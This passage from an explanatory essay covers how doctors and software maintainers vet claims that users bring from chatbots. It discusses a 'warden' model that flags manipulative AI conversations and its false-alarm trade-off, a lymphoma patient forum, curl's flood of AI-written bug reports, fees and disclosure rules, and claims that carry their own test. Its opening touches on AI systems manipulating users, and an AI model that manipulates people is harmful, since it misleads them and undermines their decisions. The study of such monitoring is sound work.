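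Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how common manipulation is. If a share q of conversations is manipulative, and a decision spoiled by a false alarm is as bad as one spoiled by manipulation, the warden helps overall when:

35.0 × q > 8.6 × (1 − q)

This is true when q is above about 20%. Few people's conversations with a chatbot are likely to include that much deliberate manipulation, so a warden this sensitive would probably do more harm than good in everyday use. The threshold would be lower if manipulation did more damage than a false alarm. Some false alarms were fairly harmless. For instance, when an honest AI asked for access to a folder, people with a warden tended to offer individual files instead.

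Most medical chatbot errors do not involve manipulation. A warden for patients would need to detect, for example, that the user had left out when the pain began, or was about to repeat one of three suggestions as if it were the only one. Wachowiak and colleagues did not test whether a warden could do this. The warden would also work from the same incomplete description as the first model, and might make the same mistakes.

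### Asking other patients

Patients also take chatbots' answers to each other. *Catch the Patient, Not the AI* (He, 2026) analysed 337 discussions that mentioned AI on House086, a Chinese forum for people with lymphoma, a blood cancer, and their carers. In one, a frightened patient asked for urgent help after a chatbot gave an alarming reading of some medical reports. Other members looked at screenshots of the reports, reassured the patient and gave practical advice. Only one suggested, briefly, that the AI might have misread the reports.

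Members often answered the patient's medical or emotional need and ignored what the AI had said, even when the patient had asked for help comparing its answer with other sources. When they discussed the AI's answer, they were more often cautious than approving. They seldom checked it point by point, but they reminded the patient that it was only one opinion among several.

That could help a patient who is about to take a single alarming answer to the doctor. About one in six of the people who brought AI into a discussion felt overwhelmed by its output. Experienced patients may also know which details an oncologist will ask about. But the study doesn't measure whether the forum's advice was right. Its categories also come from an AI model's analysis of the discussions, and the study's only author reviewed that analysis without a second human coder. The forum also adds more lay people to the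 oversight chain between the model and the doctor. It is most useful when members go back to the original report, as they did for the frightened patient, because they then have evidence that doesn't come from the chatbot.

### Rewards, fees and disclosure

Experts who receive too many weak claims can try to discourage them. Curl, the software project that closed its bug bounty, had paid between $500 and $10,000 for a security flaw, depending on its severity. A report with even a one-in-30 chance of earning $500 is worth about $17 on average to the sender if it costs nothing to send. Ending the bounty removes that incentive. It's unclear how much this helped curl, where the later improvement seems to have come mainly from better models. An audience member at the talk Brockmeier covers described a 600% rise in such reports at a project that had never paid for any.

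A fee would make people more careful about what they report, but it could also exclude good reports. One reader of Brockmeier's article suggested charging $10 per report and paying $20 back if the flaw is real. A reporter would gain or lose $10, so reporting would make financial sense only if the flaw had at least an even chance of being real. Someone whose finding had a one-in-four chance would expect to lose $5, although that is a better chance than the average report had at curl even after the improvement. An overconfident beginner whose chatbot called the flaw critical, however, might pay without hesitation. Stenberg acknowledged at the talk that any limit on bad reports makes it harder to send good ones.

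Disclosure rules have a different weakness, which is that people can hide their AI use. Curl began requiring people submitting reports to say on its form whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports, people stopped admitting it. Banning people who used AI did little, because they could open a new account the next day, and publicly shaming them helped only somewhat.

People have little reason to be honest with an expert who will think less of them for it, and many patients who hide their AI use fear this. More of them may be open about it if the clinic supplies the chatbot, as the Sichuan hospital did, or puts a friendly question about AI on its booking form.

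Experts also learn less and less from asking whether someone used AI. By April 2026, nearly everyone who reported a flaw to curl had used it, including the people who sent good reports. Asking for the prompt and the full answer would be more useful, because the expert could see what information the model had. But the expert would then have to spend time reading them, as with a transcript.

### Claims that carry their own test

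Users can send an expert some claims together with a way to check them. For example, a report that a certain input crashes a program can include a short script that triggers the crash. The maintainer can run the script in a protected environment and see whether the program crashes, even if an AI wrote the script and the sender doesn't understand it.

The expert does have to run the test, because a report can include invented results, as curl's false HTTP/3 report did.

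Mathematics has an even stronger test. A proof assistant, such as Lean, reads a proof written in a formal language and accepts it only if every step follows from the rules. A user who can't understand the proof can pass the file to a mathematician without weakening the check, because the program will normally reject the proof if the user damages it. The mathematician still has to read the statement being proved, since the program would also accept a correct proof of the wrong statement, but the statement is usually far shorter than the proof.

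Such a test makes the intermediary's competence matter less, as the odds from the earlier worked example show. If only 5% of the claims that arrive are correct, the odds that a claim is correct are about 0.053. The careful expert in that example multiplied the odds by 4.5, while a test that passes 95% of correct claims and 0.1% of wrong ones would multiply them by 950.

| Share of arriving claims that are correct | Correct after the careful expert's check | Correct after the test |
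| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 19% | 98% |
| 39% | 74% | 99.8% |

The quality of the claims the user passes on strongly affects the result when the expert works alone, but barely affects it with the test, so the user can be a poor judge of what to pass on without doing much damage. All the rates are illustrative, and the test settles only the narrow question it was built for. For example, it can show whether curl crashes, but not whether an attacker could exploit the crash.

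Strictly requiring tests would also exclude some people with valid claims. A user may notice that a program sometimes leaks data but be unable to reproduce the leak. The requirement is fairer than it used to be because AI can now write many of the scripts that such users couldn't, but rare and intermittent faults are still hard to demonstrate.

Most medical claims can't take this form. Whether a headache is a migraine depends on what is happening in the patient's head, and the patient can't attach a file that would settle it. Even an examination or a scan often gives only a probable answer. Treatment decisions also depend on what the patient fears and is willing to put up with, which no test can check.

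Parts of a medical claim can still be easy to check. A doctor can quickly look up whether two drugs interact, or redo the arithmetic for a dose. Patients can also bring the evidence the AI used, such as the laboratory report, a dated photograph of a rash or a week of blood pressure readings. The doctor can then interpret it directly, so an error in the AI's reading does less harm. But this works only for evidence that someone has recorded. A doctor who gave records priority over the patient's own account could miss a case where the only warning sign is how suddenly the pain began.
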